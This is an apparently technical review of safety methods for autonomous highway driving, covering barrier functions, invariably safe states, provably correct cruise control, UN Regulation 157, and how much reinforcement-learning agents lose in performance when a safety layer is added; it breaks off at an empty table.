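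Limited braking force is a separate problem. Ames and colleagues want the car to stay within comfortable limits, for example 0.3 times gravity, or 2.9 m/s². Suppose it approaches a stationary queue at 120 km/h. With $k = 0.5$, the barrier condition first requires braking at a gap of 127 m, but a car that brakes at 2.9 m/s² needs 189 m to stop. The car could then not satisfy both the hard constraint and the force limit, even with slack in the speed goal. To avoid this, they construct a further barrier function that accounts for the limited braking force. *Supplemental material for “Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs”* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) derives such functions from a model without air resistance, which is cautious because drag helps the car slow down.

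Cut-ins are harder for this method. If a driver merges 30 m ahead at the same speed of 120 km/h, $h$ drops to −30 m and the guarantee no longer applies, because the car is already outside the safe set. With $k = 0.5$, the formula would require braking at 8.3 m/s², close to an emergency stop, for a gap that many people would accept. A smaller $k$ makes the response gentler, but also makes the car slow down earlier in ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) proposes an adaptive barrier function to reduce this sort of excess caution and tests it on cruise control.

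The program also considers only the present moment. It will hold the car behind a slow leader for an hour because it does not represent the benefit of changing lanes. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes a related problem in its title: a controller of this type can settle permanently in an unwanted state. Krasowski and colleagues add that barrier functions cannot easily guarantee a particular way of avoiding a collision, such as turning to a prescribed side.

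### Breaking the least important rule first

Ranking the rules lets a planner choose a path even when the car cannot obey all of them. In minimum-violation planning, the planner scores each candidate path by how badly it breaks each rule. It compares paths on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to settle ties. Suppose the order is no collision, then safe distance, then desired speed. In the example, holding 120 km/h and slowing to 90 km/h both avoid a collision within ten seconds. Only slowing down keeps the safe distance, so the planner chooses that. When every path breaks the distance rule for a while after a cut-in, the planner can still choose the one that breaks it least. Gundana and Kress-Gazit mention earlier work by Lindemann and Dimarogonas that loosens barrier conditions in a similar way when several robots have conflicting tasks.

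A ranking guarantees only that no available path does better on the top rule, so the car may still break that rule. A strict order can also produce absurd choices. If distance always outranks progress, the planner will miss an exit to avoid being 10 cm too close for a tenth of a second. Designers can soften this with tolerances, such as the three seconds that Maierhofer and colleagues allow after a cut-in, but each tolerance is another judgement about how much risk to accept for progress.

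Traffic law settles some of these judgements. For instance, avoiding a crash takes priority over the ban on braking abruptly without a reason. But the law does not rank every pair of rules, and the manufacturer's engineers will rank the rest unless a regulator does. A written ranking at least lets outsiders see and dispute these choices, which are much harder to read from the weights in a reward.

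### Weighted rewards and limits on the average

A collision penalty in the reward determines how much collision risk is worth taking to make progress. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point, a collision subtracts $c$ points and standing still earns nothing. An attempt that ends in a collision with probability $p$ and otherwise succeeds has an expected reward of $(1 - p) - cp$, which is more than standing still earns whenever $p < 1/(1 + c)$. With $c = 1$, the agent gains on average from any attempt with a collision risk below 50%. With $c = 5$, the limit is about 17%, still far above what anyone would accept on a road.

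Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, tried a range of such weights. Their simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, with another car and a pedestrian nearby. The study is old and concerns a junction, where a car can usually wait, so its numbers don't carry over to highways. It still shows clearly what weights can and cannot do.

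Bouton and colleagues varied the collision penalty between 1 and 5 points and added a small penalty per action. At a collision penalty of 5, the car never left its starting position. Staying there cannot have been the best policy under the reward, since other trained agents crossed with a collision rate below 1% and would have scored well even with the higher penalty. The agent probably crashed so often during its early random attempts that it learned to stay put, although they don't examine the cause.

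Their alternative took collisions out of the agent's hands. From a model of the junction, they calculated the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without a collision after each possible action. The agent could then choose only among actions for which this probability exceeded 0.9999. If no action qualified, it followed the safest available policy. They tested each agent in 10,000 simulations:

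| Scenario | Weighted reward: collisions | Weighted reward: time steps | Restricted actions: collisions | Restricted actions: time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.63% | 22.7 | 0% | 17.2 |
| One car | 0.20% | 14.8 | 0% | 22.4 |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.96% | 22.2 | 0% | 28.5 |

With both a car and a pedestrian, the restricted agent took 28% longer and had no collisions. With only a pedestrian, it was both safer and faster, perhaps because it no longer had to learn which actions were dangerous. Bouton and colleagues then varied the weights for both types of agent and plotted collision rate against crossing time. The best combinations form a frontier, where a designer can improve one measure only by worsening the other. The restricted agent achieved combinations that no tested weighting of the ordinary reward did. Its guarantee depends on the model, which Bouton and colleagues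 say must be conservative for the result to hold in the real world.

A constrained Markov decision process replaces the fixed exchange rate with a budget. Besides the reward, each step has a cost $c_k$, for example 1 if the car is too close and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\right] \leq d,$$

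where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value and $d$ is the budget. A common training method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight, raises the weight while the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it when the agent is under. The designer no longer has to guess the weight and only has to decide how much violation is acceptable. That number is easier to discuss and to justify.

But the budget applies to the average over all runs. A policy can meet it by driving perfectly on 99 quiet trips and tailgating throughout the hundredth, in dense traffic. The same total could also come from tailgating for a fraction of a second on every trip, which may be far less dangerous. If the designer assigns an undiscounted cost of 1, counted once, to any run with a violation, the expected cost equals the probability of an unsafe run, which is what a probabilistic guarantee needs to bound. Training only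 pushes the policy towards the budget, and the agent can exceed it during training, so somebody still has to check the finished policy separately.

### Keeping the two requirements apart

Krasowski and colleagues also start from the problem that when one temporal-logic formula describes the whole task, its safety and performance parts may conflict. Besides giving the user feedback, one response is to trade the two off, which they reject because it gives no explicit guarantee for safety alone. For instance, if a learned policy satisfies the joint formula in 95% of runs, no one may know whether the other 5% contain late arrivals or crashes.

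They therefore write only the safety specification in STL and leave performance to the learning agent, which makes small changes to the safe controller's commands. In the car-following example, the specification would contain only the gap rule. A car that slows to 90 km/h satisfies it, so the conflict cannot make the problem unsolvable. The reward is also simpler because it needs no collision penalty. In their robot experiment, the reward was based only on how much closer the agent's command brought the robot to the goal than the safe controller's command would have.

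Ames et al. and Bouton et al. also put safety first, but Ames et al.'s cruise controller requires equations for the vehicle's motion, and Bouton et al.'s junction agent requires the probability of every transition. Krasowski et al.'s method requires only a simulator and a safe controller whose inner workings can be unknown.

The drawback is that the agent searches only near the safe controller, so it may miss the best solution to the joint problem. Suppose the lane to the left is empty in the example. If the ego vehicle moves over within two seconds, it is still 83 m behind the slower car when it leaves the lane. It keeps its speed of 120 km/h and never comes closer than 60 m to a vehicle ahead of it in its own lane, so it meets both requirements. But if the safe controller always stays in its lane and the agent may adjust its steering and acceleration only slightly, the agent will never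 make that lane change. It may instead learn to follow the slow car a little more efficiently, at 90 km/h.

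## Why does a safe controller usually still exist?

Suppose an ego vehicle is driving at 120 km/h, 100 m behind a car driving at 90 km/h. It cannot stay in its lane and keep both its speed and a safe distance. If it only has to keep a safe distance, it can brake now or in a few seconds, gently or hard, and settle at 90 km/h or at 70 km/h. Safety requires only that the vehicle always has at least one way to continue without a collision, and it can meet that requirement even if it makes no progress.

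### States that stay safe

A car that is clear of other vehicles now may still be unable to avoid a crash. Suppose it is travelling at 120 km/h, 40 m from a stationary queue. Even if it brakes at 10 m/s², it needs 56 m to stop, so unless it can steer around the queue, it is in an inevitable collision state, meaning that it will crash whatever it does.

Pek and Althoff (2018), in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, define the opposite kind of state. Let $F_t$ be the set of states in which the ego vehicle touches nothing at time $t$, wherever the other vehicles may have moved by then. The invariably safe states at time $t$ are

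$$S_t = \{\,x \in F_t : \text{some control rule keeps the vehicle in } F_\tau \text{ at every later time } \tau\,\}.$$

Pek and Althoff find these states by working backwards from a standstill. If the vehicle ahead has stopped and the ego vehicle stands behind it in the same lane, the ego vehicle can stay safe forever by not moving. A slightly earlier state is safe if a short collision-free movement leads from it to that standstill. Repeating this step yields safe states for earlier and earlier times.

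The full set takes too long to compute in most traffic situations, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller one. It contains every state in which the ego vehicle keeps the safe distance to the vehicle ahead. By definition, this distance lets the ego vehicle stop behind a leader that brakes fully, and stay there. If the leader brakes less hard, it is further along the road at every moment, so the same response leaves more room. The ego vehicle therefore has a safe response whatever the leader does. Its safety also depends on the drivers beside and behind it keeping a safe distance, as traffic rules require.

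The smaller set also contains states from which the car can swerve into the next lane and have a safe distance there. At high speed, swerving often takes less room than stopping. With 8 m/s² available for braking or steering, and ignoring reaction time, a car at 120 km/h needs 69 m to stop but, by Pek and Althoff's formula, only 31 m to move 3.5 m sideways. The set leaves out some safe states, such as those where the car must brake and steer at once, so a planner that relies on it will sometimes reject a safe manoeuvre. In return, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

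### The induction argument

A planner can use these states to stay safe indefinitely:

1. The car starts in an invariably safe state, with a fallback manoeuvre that the planner has already verified.
2. The planner proposes a next short movement. A checker tests whether the movement is collision-free and ends in another invariably safe state, from which a new fallback exists.
3. If the proposal passes, the car carries it out and stores the new fallback.
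4. If the proposal fails, the car carries out the fallback it already has.

The old fallback is still valid in step 4 because the checker tested it against everything the other drivers were allowed to do, which includes what they have done since. So if the car has a verified plan at one step, it also has one at the next.

In the example, if the specification is the safe distance alone, a reaction time of 0.3 s and maximum braking of 10 m/s² for both cars give a safe distance of 34 m. The ego vehicle can hold 120 km/h for 7.9 s before the gap shrinks to 34 m and the next proposal fails. It then has to slow down, but as long as the leader keeps its speed, braking at 2.3 m/s², well below the maximum, is enough to preserve the safe distance.

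The four steps don't depend on how good the proposals are. If every proposal fails, the car slows down and eventually stops. This is the main reason to accept Krasowski and colleagues' remark that a safe controller often exists on a highway. The controller only has to keep one safe option available, and a car that already has one can avoid giving it up.

### A cruise control with a proof

In *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021), Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek turned this argument into a working controller for driving in a single lane. A nominal controller, built for comfort, proposes an acceleration every 0.1 s. It needs no verification and assumes that the vehicles ahead will hold their speed. Before the car executes a proposal, a second program compares where the leader would stop if it braked fully from now on with where the ego vehicle would stop if it followed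 the proposal for one step and then made an emergency stop. If the ego vehicle would stop too far forward, the emergency controller takes over.

Comparing stopping points is enough here because Althoff and colleagues assume that the leader can brake slightly harder (10.5 m/s²) than the ego vehicle (10 m/s²).

The system is comfortable because its emergency stop builds up gradually. The danger has usually passed before the car brakes fully, and the controller returns to normal driving as soon as a new proposal passes the check. But a gradual stop takes more distance. If braking increases steadily to 10 m/s² over one second, stopping from 120 km/h takes 16 m more than with immediate full braking. Althoff and colleagues' braking profile starts even more gently, so the car has to follow at a greater distance.

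The controller also accounts for vehicles beyond the nearest one. If a van ahead swerves around a broken-down car that was hidden from the ego vehicle, the broken-down car then matters more than the van. The controller therefore calculates a safe acceleration for each relevant vehicle ahead and uses the lowest.

Althoff and colleagues put 31 people in a BMW driving simulator and compared the new controller with BMW's existing cruise control in five scenarios. On average, participants rated the new controller at least as high as the existing system for comfort and for the feeling of safety in every scenario. The largest difference came when a faster car merged smoothly ahead. The new controller scored 4.7 out of 5 for comfort, and the existing system scored 2.2. In the same scenario, 81% of participants thought the existing system had braked unnecessarily or too sharply, compared with 3% for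 the new one.

The comparison was fairly easy to win. The existing system aimed for a 1.8 s gap and had no special response to cut-ins, and participants could not feel the car brake because the simulator was static. Both systems also did badly when the car approached the end of a traffic jam at high speed, and participants said both braked too late. The study still shows that a proof need not make a cruise control unpleasant to use.

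Other researchers have produced provably correct cruise controls. In *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016) started from industry standards written in temporal logic and synthesized controllers in two ways. Althoff and colleagues object that such methods often need several gigabytes of memory. With their own design, engineers can replace the nominal controller, even with a neural network, without recertifying the system's safety.

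### Verifying manoeuvres while driving

A cruise control cannot change lanes or turn. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to steering. The system takes a trajectory of several seconds from any planner and verifies only a short first part. It then attaches a fail-safe trajectory, a complete path to a standstill in an area where stopping is acceptable.

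The system first predicts every place that other road users could legally occupy. It then works out where the ego vehicle could drive without entering those places, chooses a corridor through that area, and optimizes a smooth path along it. This took 177 ms on average, which left a reasonable margin in the published scenarios, where a new cycle began every 600 ms. If a calculation takes too long, the car continues with the last plan that passed.

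Pek and colleagues recorded real city traffic with a BMW test car, then ran the system on the recordings. One recording showed a left turn across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane, and another showed a pedestrian stepping into the road while looking at his phone. They tried three planners, one of which ignored all other road users to imitate a learning agent that had not yet learned to avoid collisions. The system kept the car safe with all three. In the left turn, the planner that ignored traffic caused braking of up to 6 m/s² but only a short delay. In the pedestrian recording, it averaged a slightly higher speed than a planner that tried to avoid collisions (6.36 m/s compared with 6.09 m/s).

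This is good evidence that the fallback can make up for a very poor planner, such as one early in reinforcement learning. It is much weaker evidence about highways, because the cars moved at around 20 km/h and the people in a recording cannot react to the ego vehicle. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) also reports more than a hundred tests with a real BMW, including some in which the car avoided simulated vehicles and pedestrians. A separate numerical experiment covered a cut-in on a highway.

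### Where the premises can fail

The induction argument is valid, so any doubt has to concern its premises.

The initial state has to be safe. Althoff and colleagues' cruise control does not switch on until it has verified a fallback. A safe start is easy to arrange for a parked car and harder in moving traffic. More than a third of the drivers Maierhofer and colleagues checked violated the safe distance at some point, and a controller that takes over at such a moment may start in an unsafe state. This can also happen in the highD scenarios, where the ego vehicle starts from a human driver's recorded position and speed. This is partly why a safe controller exists "often" rather than always.

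The car's braking limits also have to be right. Althoff and colleagues base the leader's limit on the best tyres on sale, and say this adds little extra caution because tyres perform fairly alike. Rain matters much less when following another car than when approaching a stationary obstacle, because it affects both cars. If the road allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 111 m to stop from 120 km/h instead of 56 m. The greatest danger when following is a fault that only the ego vehicle has, such as worn tyres, because the leader can then stop much sooner.

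Sensors are a harder problem. Althoff and colleagues assume that a stationary vehicle stands at the edge of the area the ego vehicle can see, and they limit the car's speed so that it can stop within its 200 m sensor range. They also replace every measured position and speed with a range of possible values and use the most dangerous one. One option is a range wide enough to include 99.994% of readings, if the errors follow a normal distribution. At ten readings a second, about two an hour would fall outside the range for each measured quantity. Most of these errors would be small and half would be harmless, but a proof that relies on the ranges guarantees safety only with some probability. The ranges don't account for a vehicle within view that the sensors miss entirely. Pek and Althoff also assume that the software is correct and that backup hardware takes over when a component fails.

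The last premise is that other drivers obey the rules. When someone breaks a rule, the system built by Pek and colleagues adapts its prediction and looks for a new fallback, but there may not be one. Pek and colleagues avoided this problem with the distracted pedestrian by assuming in advance that he might step into the road. Assuming in advance that every rule might be broken would leave too little room to drive.

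Some manoeuvres are more dangerous than others when other drivers break the rules. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* describes a point of no return in a planned overtaking manoeuvre, after which the car can no longer safely abandon the manoeuvre, and a later point at which the car is certain to complete it. Between these points, the car depends on everyone else behaving as predicted. The proposed planner makes this stretch as short as possible before the car sets off.

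### An illegal cut-in

Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 120 km/h when a car at 100 km/h merges 8 m ahead of it. With the braking limits from the cruise control and a reaction time of 0.3 s, the safe distance would be about 29 m. The other driver has broken the rules, and the ego vehicle has lost its guarantee through no fault of its own. What happens next depends on both drivers:

| Merging car | Ego vehicle after 0.3 s | Result |
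|---|---|---|
| Holds 100 km/h | Brakes at 3 m/s² | Gap shrinks to 1.2 m, safe distance restored after 3.0 s |
| Holds 100 km/h | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Gap shrinks to 3.2 m, safe distance restored after 1.9 s |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | Brakes at 10 m/s² | Gap shrinks to 3.9 m, no collision |
| Brakes at 10.5 m/s² | Brakes at 10 m/s² | Collision after 1.0 s, at a speed difference of 33 km/h |

In the last row, the ego vehicle is in an inevitable collision state from the moment of the cut-in, unless it can steer away. But whether a collision is inevitable depends on what the other car does next. If the controller assumed the other car would behave in the worst possible way, it would have to brake fully after every tight merge.

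Althoff and colleagues therefore assume that a merging car brakes at no more than 2 m/s². The ego vehicle can then avoid a collision if the initial gap is more than about 4 m. The controller has to restore the safe distance within a clearing time that the designer chooses. It stays within comfort limits if possible and drops them otherwise. If a collision is inevitable even under the milder assumption, the controller brakes fully to reduce the impact.

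The controller also treats a car as already having merged once the car has drifted more than 0.4 m from the centre of its lane and pointed at least two degrees away from it for half a second. This can give the controller more time to react, but it won't help if a driver swerves abruptly.

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, applies a similar idea to a learning agent that directly controls steering and acceleration on a highway. A safety layer finds the command closest to the agent's that satisfies a set of barrier conditions based on invariably safe states. After an illegal cut-in, there may be no such command, because the default setting requires the ego vehicle to return to the safe set within one time step of 0.04 s. The layer first relaxes the condition for the car behind, so that the ego vehicle only has to avoid hitting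 that car, not leave it a safe distance. If there is still no valid command, the layer also allows more time to return to the safe set.

Wang describes this as restoring safety as soon as possible, but her formula balances a fast return to safety against staying close to the agent's command, so the agent can still influence how quickly the car recovers. She also acknowledges that her limit on the sideways movement of illegally merging cars is not formally correct.

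All of these methods guarantee a response to a cut-in but not the absence of a collision.

### Is it enough not to be at fault?

Legal safety therefore allows crashes that involve the ego vehicle but are not its fault. This is a serious limitation, though no definition can rule out every such crash.

Koschi compares legal safety with other definitions of safety. Passive safety requires only that the ego vehicle is at rest when a collision occurs. This suits a slow mobile robot, but on a road it would permit a car to stop so suddenly that nobody behind could avoid it. Not-at-fault driving requires the ego vehicle to avoid collisions while it is moving, but allows it to stop anywhere. Unlike both, legal safety requires the ego vehicle to follow the rules on where and how it may stop, which matters on a highway.

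Still, legal safety shouldn't be the only aim, because a car could meet the definition and do nothing about a driver who is obviously about to swerve into its lane. Designers can require more, as Althoff and colleagues do by having the car react early to merging cars. The number of crashes that remain depends on how other people drive, and it can only be measured with crash statistics from real fleets.

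### The trouble with stopping

Every fallback in the induction argument ends with the car at rest. This is usually harmless at a junction, but a car stopped in a live motorway lane is very dangerous. A driver approaching at 120 km/h who reacts after two seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 136 m to stop.

The car should rarely complete the fallback. When the leader is moving, the car gains room as soon as it starts to brake, so a new proposal soon passes and normal driving resumes. If the leader stops, the whole lane is stopping anyway.

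Even a brief emergency stop puts the driver behind at risk, as Althoff and colleagues point out. With a 1.4 s gap and equal braking, a driver who reacts within one second will stop in time, but one who takes two seconds will not. The law would normally hold the driver behind responsible, so the ego vehicle remains legally safe, but the proof shifts part of the risk to that driver.

If the planner fails completely, no new proposal arrives and the car stops. Pek and colleagues require their fail-safe trajectories to end in designated safe areas. On a motorway, the natural choice would be the hard shoulder, but a car in the left lane of three has to cross two lanes to get there, and in dense traffic nobody can guarantee two large enough gaps. Some stretches have no hard shoulder at all. Under the assumptions of the proof, the car always has a fallback that stays in its lane, but it may not have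 one that ends where a passenger would want to stop.

### What regulators require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since January 2021. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the regulation's history, *UN R157*.

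Its rule for cut-ins resembles the one in Althoff and colleagues' cruise control. The 2021 text, reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, requires the car to keep a minimum following distance. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must restore that distance at the next available opportunity without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. The clause doesn't set a number of seconds for this, but the designer of Althoff and colleagues' controller must choose one. The choice matters because gentler braking leaves the car too close for longer, as the cut-in example shows.

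The 2023 amendments also added provisions on minimal risk manoeuvres, in which the system stops the car when it can't continue and the driver doesn't take over. This is the regulatory counterpart of a fail-safe trajectory, and it raises the same question of where on a motorway the car should stop.

The regulation differs from the research mainly in the evidence it accepts. For the distance rule, the manufacturer has to satisfy an independent technical service through a set of tests and an inspection of its safety approach. A controller can therefore be approved without a proof that it always has a safe action available. The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in January 2026 a United Nations working party reviewed amendments to this regulation and ten others to make them suitable for vehicles with automated driving systems.

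## How much performance does safety cost in highway experiments?

In the two clearest highway comparisons, adding a safety layer changed the share of test scenarios in which the car reached its assigned target area, with effects ranging from a loss of 22 percentage points to a gain of 10. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff found losses in 2020, and Wang found a gain in one kind of traffic and losses in another in 2022. Each study compared agents trained with and without a safety layer on the same German recordings. Both studies are old by machine learning standards, and a better learner might lose less with the same layer.

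### Blocking unsafe actions

Action masking removes unsafe options before the agent chooses. *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018) takes a similar approach, combining a learning agent with formal verification. On simulated highways, the agent caused no collisions and outperformed a complex rule-based driver. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff then used recorded traffic.

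Before each choice, their safety layer checks the agent's three ordinary actions and discards any that would leave the road. For each remaining action, a planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 s with different final speeds and positions, drops those the car cannot physically drive, and picks the best by a cost function. The layer adds a full-braking manoeuvre to the end of the chosen trajectory and compares the car's path with every place the surrounding vehicles could legally reach. An action passes if the two never overlap and the car ends in an invariably safe state. The car never drives the added braking manoeuvre, which only shows that the car could still reach a safe state. If no action passes, the fallback cruise control takes over.

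The mask then enters the agent's choice. The agent's neural network gives each action $i$ a weight $y_i$, and the agent takes the action with the largest value of

$$\log y_i - \log(-\log u_i),$$

where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The random term makes each action come up in proportion to its weight. For an action that fails the check, the layer sets $u_i$ to zero. The random term becomes minus infinity, so that action can never win. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for changing left, 0.3 for continuing and 0.2 for changing right. If the layer rules out the change to the left, the agent continues with probability 0.6 and changes right with probability 0.4.

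Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained four agents on 80% of their highD scenarios and tested them on the rest. Two had a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations, and two had a feedforward network, which receives only the current one. All four used proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

| Agent | Safety layer | Reached goal | Caused a collision |
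|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | No | 95.0% | 1.3% |
| Feedforward | No | 97.1% | 0.8% |
| Recurrent | Yes | 87.5% | 0% |
| Feedforward | Yes | 75.4% | 0% |

The collision figures leave out crashes that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as a replayed car running into it from behind.

Using the safety layer in both training and testing lowered the share of scenarios in which the recurrent agent reached the goal by 7.5 percentage points, and the feedforward agent's share by 21.7. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff also tested the agents trained without the layer with it switched on. Both reached the goal in 87% of scenarios and caused no collisions, so blocking actions on the road lowered their success rates by 8 to 10 points. Training with the layer caused no further drop for the recurrent agent, but a further drop of about 12 points for the feedforward agent. With only one agent of each type, this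 further drop may partly have been bad luck in training.

Some of the 8 to 10 points lost may be unavoidable, if some goals can be reached only by following too closely. The rest would come from the layer's caution. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff acknowledge that their agent drives more cautiously than people do, especially in dense traffic, where the predicted positions of other cars leave little free space. Their results don't show how much of the loss comes from each cause.

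The averages are also weak evidence about difficult lane changes, because the recorded drivers changed lanes only about once in ten scenarios. A car that stayed in its lane and kept up with traffic might have reached around nine goals in ten, more than any of the agents did with the layer on. The study did not test such a car or report separate results for the scenarios that needed a lane change. The agents' average speeds were almost identical to those of the human drivers, so the performance lost to safety appeared mainly as missed goals.

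Training also took 16 times as long with the layer. An average training step took 5.46 s with the layer and 0.112 s without it, because the layer has to check every possible action. The agents with the layer needed a third as many steps, which partly offset the slower steps.

### How large would the collision penalty have to be?

The same results show why a penalty for collisions does not make a car safe. Counting only the 100 points for reaching the goal and the 100 lost for a collision, the recurrent agent without the layer earns an average of

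$$100 \times 0.950 - 100 \times 0.013 = 93.7$$

points per test, while its safe counterpart earns 87.5. By the designers' own scoring, the agent that crashes is the better driver.

A collision penalty of $c$ points reverses the order only if $95.0 - 0.013\,c < 87.5$, so $c$ has to exceed about 577. For the feedforward agents, the penalty has to exceed about 2,700.

Even a penalty of 577 points is far too low, because it treats a crash as no worse than missing six exits. A designer who considers a crash as bad as 10,000 missed exits would set the penalty at a million points. An agent that crashes in 1.3% of runs would then lose an average of 13,000 points per run, but could gain at most 100 by reaching the goal. It would probably learn little about reaching exits until it had almost stopped crashing, and it might learn to avoid driving altogether, as one of Bouton and colleagues' agents did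 at a junction.

The calculation compares finished agents. An agent trained with a penalty of 577 would drive differently, and might crash less often, so the number is not a recommended setting. It also leaves out the smaller reward terms, one of which has an odd effect of its own. For driving too close, the agent loses

$$10\left(\frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{d} - 1\right)$$

points per step, where $d$ is the actual gap. At 120 km/h behind a car at the same speed, the study's formula gives a safe distance of 10.7 m. A gap of 1 m therefore costs 97 points per step, almost as much as a crash. A crash also ends the run, and with it the penalties, so an agent stuck that close for two steps could lose fewer points by crashing. Nothing in the results suggests that the agents learned to do this, but it is easy to create such an incentive by accident when every danger has a price in points.

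### Correcting the agent's commands

A menu of three actions limits what an agent can do. Wang let her agent choose the acceleration and the turning rate directly. Masking doesn't suit this case well, because there are infinitely many possible commands, so her safety layer replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. If the agent proposes $u_{\text{RL}}$, the layer solves

$$\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{RL}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A u \leq b,$$

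where the constraints in $A$ and $b$ come from control barrier functions. If the agent's own command satisfies them, it passes unchanged. If no command does, as can happen after an illegal cut-in, the layer relaxes them.

For following in a lane, the layer assumes that the leader may brake fully at any moment. With Wang's default setting of 3 per second for the barrier constant, the condition limits the ego vehicle's acceleration to

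$$a \leq a_{\max}\left(\frac{3h}{v} - 1\right),$$

where $h$ is the spare distance, $v$ the ego vehicle's speed and $a_{\max}$ its maximum braking. Suppose both cars drive at 120 km/h and can brake at 10 m/s². In Wang's formula, all of the gap then counts as spare. At a gap of 11.1 m, the limit is zero and the car can hold its speed. At 8 m, an agent that wants to hold its speed has to brake at 2.8 m/s² instead.

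Wang tested her agents on highD and in the traffic simulator SUMO, where other cars respond to the ego vehicle. The reward for one of her two safe agents also included a penalty for each correction.

| Agent | highD: goal | highD: collision | SUMO: goal | SUMO: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 83.36% | 3.07% | 88.01% | 0.89% |
| Layer | 93.22% | 0% | 68.78% | 0% |
| Layer and correction penalty | 88.11% | 0% | 82.42% | 0% |

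On highD, the layer raised the goal-reaching rate by almost 10 points. Less than half of this gain came from fewer accidents, since the agent without the layer crashed or left the road in only 3.8% of tests. That agent also ran out of time in 12.9% of tests, compared with 6.8% for the safe agent. Wang attributes the improvement to the layer handling safety, which leaves the agent with an easier task to learn. This explanation is plausible, and the result means that safety doesn't always reduce performance.

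The result was the opposite in SUMO, where the safe agent ran out of time in 31% of tests, compared with 11% for the agent without a layer. The correction penalty recovered most of the loss, but a gap of 5.6 points remained. Wang states in the abstract that the safe agent reaches the goal as often as an agent without a layer, which is true for highD but not for SUMO.

Wang's layer is also more permissive than most because she simplifies the formula by assuming that every driver reacts instantly and that all cars brake equally hard. The safe distance between two cars at the same speed is then zero, even when a human is driving the car behind the ego vehicle. With a reaction time of one second, that driver would need 33 m at 120 km/h. A layer that allowed for human reactions would block more lane changes, and the goal-reaching rate would probably fall.

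The 93% is not directly comparable with the 87.5% from 2020, because Wang's scenarios lasted 40 s instead of about 12.5 s and she used different training and test sets.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

Wang's results differ between the two kinds of traffic, so it is unclear which results to trust. Researchers can use each kind of traffic to answer questions that they can't answer with the other.

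Replayed traffic contains gaps and speeds that really occurred, so it is the better test of whether a safety layer's predictions cover what drivers do. If a recorded car leaves the area predicted for it, an assumption of the proof has failed. Replay is a poor test of merging, however, because the cars behind never make room for the ego vehicle. In a later study, Wang and Althoff drove the ego vehicle through replayed highD traffic with random commands and a safety layer, and 11.5% of scenarios ended because another vehicle caused a collision. Many of those drivers would presumably have braked in real life.

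Replay can also make the task too easy. When researchers delete a car from a recording, the drivers around it still behave as if it were there. The car behind leaves a gap that moves along the deleted car's path to the goal, so an agent that stays near this path will have room to drive. The goal-reaching rates on highD may therefore be higher than the same agents would achieve among drivers who had not already made room for them.

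Without a safety layer, Wang's agent collided less than a third as often in SUMO as on highD, as one would expect if simulated drivers compensated for its mistakes. How much they compensate depends on the driver model, so an agent that merges aggressively can score well among polite simulated drivers and badly among impatient real ones. A safety layer doesn't benefit from polite drivers in this way, because it assumes that others will give way no more than the rules require.

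The fall in SUMO may also be due to unfamiliar traffic, since Wang appears to have trained all her agents on highD and then tested them in the simulator. Her results don't show how much of the fall came from the traffic being unfamiliar and how much from it being reactive. To find out, she would have had to train a second set of agents in SUMO.

The SUMO figures are still more relevant for estimating how much safety reduces performance on a busy road, because a car that has to reach an exit in dense traffic usually depends on other drivers reacting to it. Those figures suggest a reduction of between 6 and 19 points, but they come from only one simulator's drivers and a lenient safe distance.

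### Agents that depend on their safety layer

An agent trained with a safety layer can depend on it to avoid collisions. When Krasowski, Wang and Althoff removed the layer from their safe agents, the recurrent agent collided in 23% of tests and the feedforward agent in 27%, compared with about 1% for agents trained without a layer. The safe agents had never encountered dangerous situations or the resulting penalties during training, so they had not learned to avoid such situations.

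Wang found the same effect with continuous commands. Without the layer, her safe agent collided in 29% of the highD tests and left the road in another 19%. In SUMO, it collided in 4.5% of tests and left the road in 34%. The agent seems to have relied on the layer even to stay on the road.

This matters if the layer fails, for instance because of a software fault or because it doesn't finish its calculation in time. It also matters to anyone who judges an agent by its record, because a perfect score with the layer switched on may be due entirely to the layer.

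The penalty for corrections is one remedy. At each step, it subtracts

$$50\,\frac{|\text{correction to turning rate}|}{\text{maximum turning rate}} + 50\,\frac{|\text{correction to acceleration}|}{\text{maximum acceleration}}$$

points. A correction of a tenth of the maximum acceleration costs 5 points. With one command every 0.04 s, eight seconds of such corrections cost as much as the 1,000 points that Wang gives for reaching the goal. The agent therefore has a strong reason to propose commands that the layer will accept.

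| Layer removed for testing | highD: collision | highD: goal | SUMO: collision | SUMO: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
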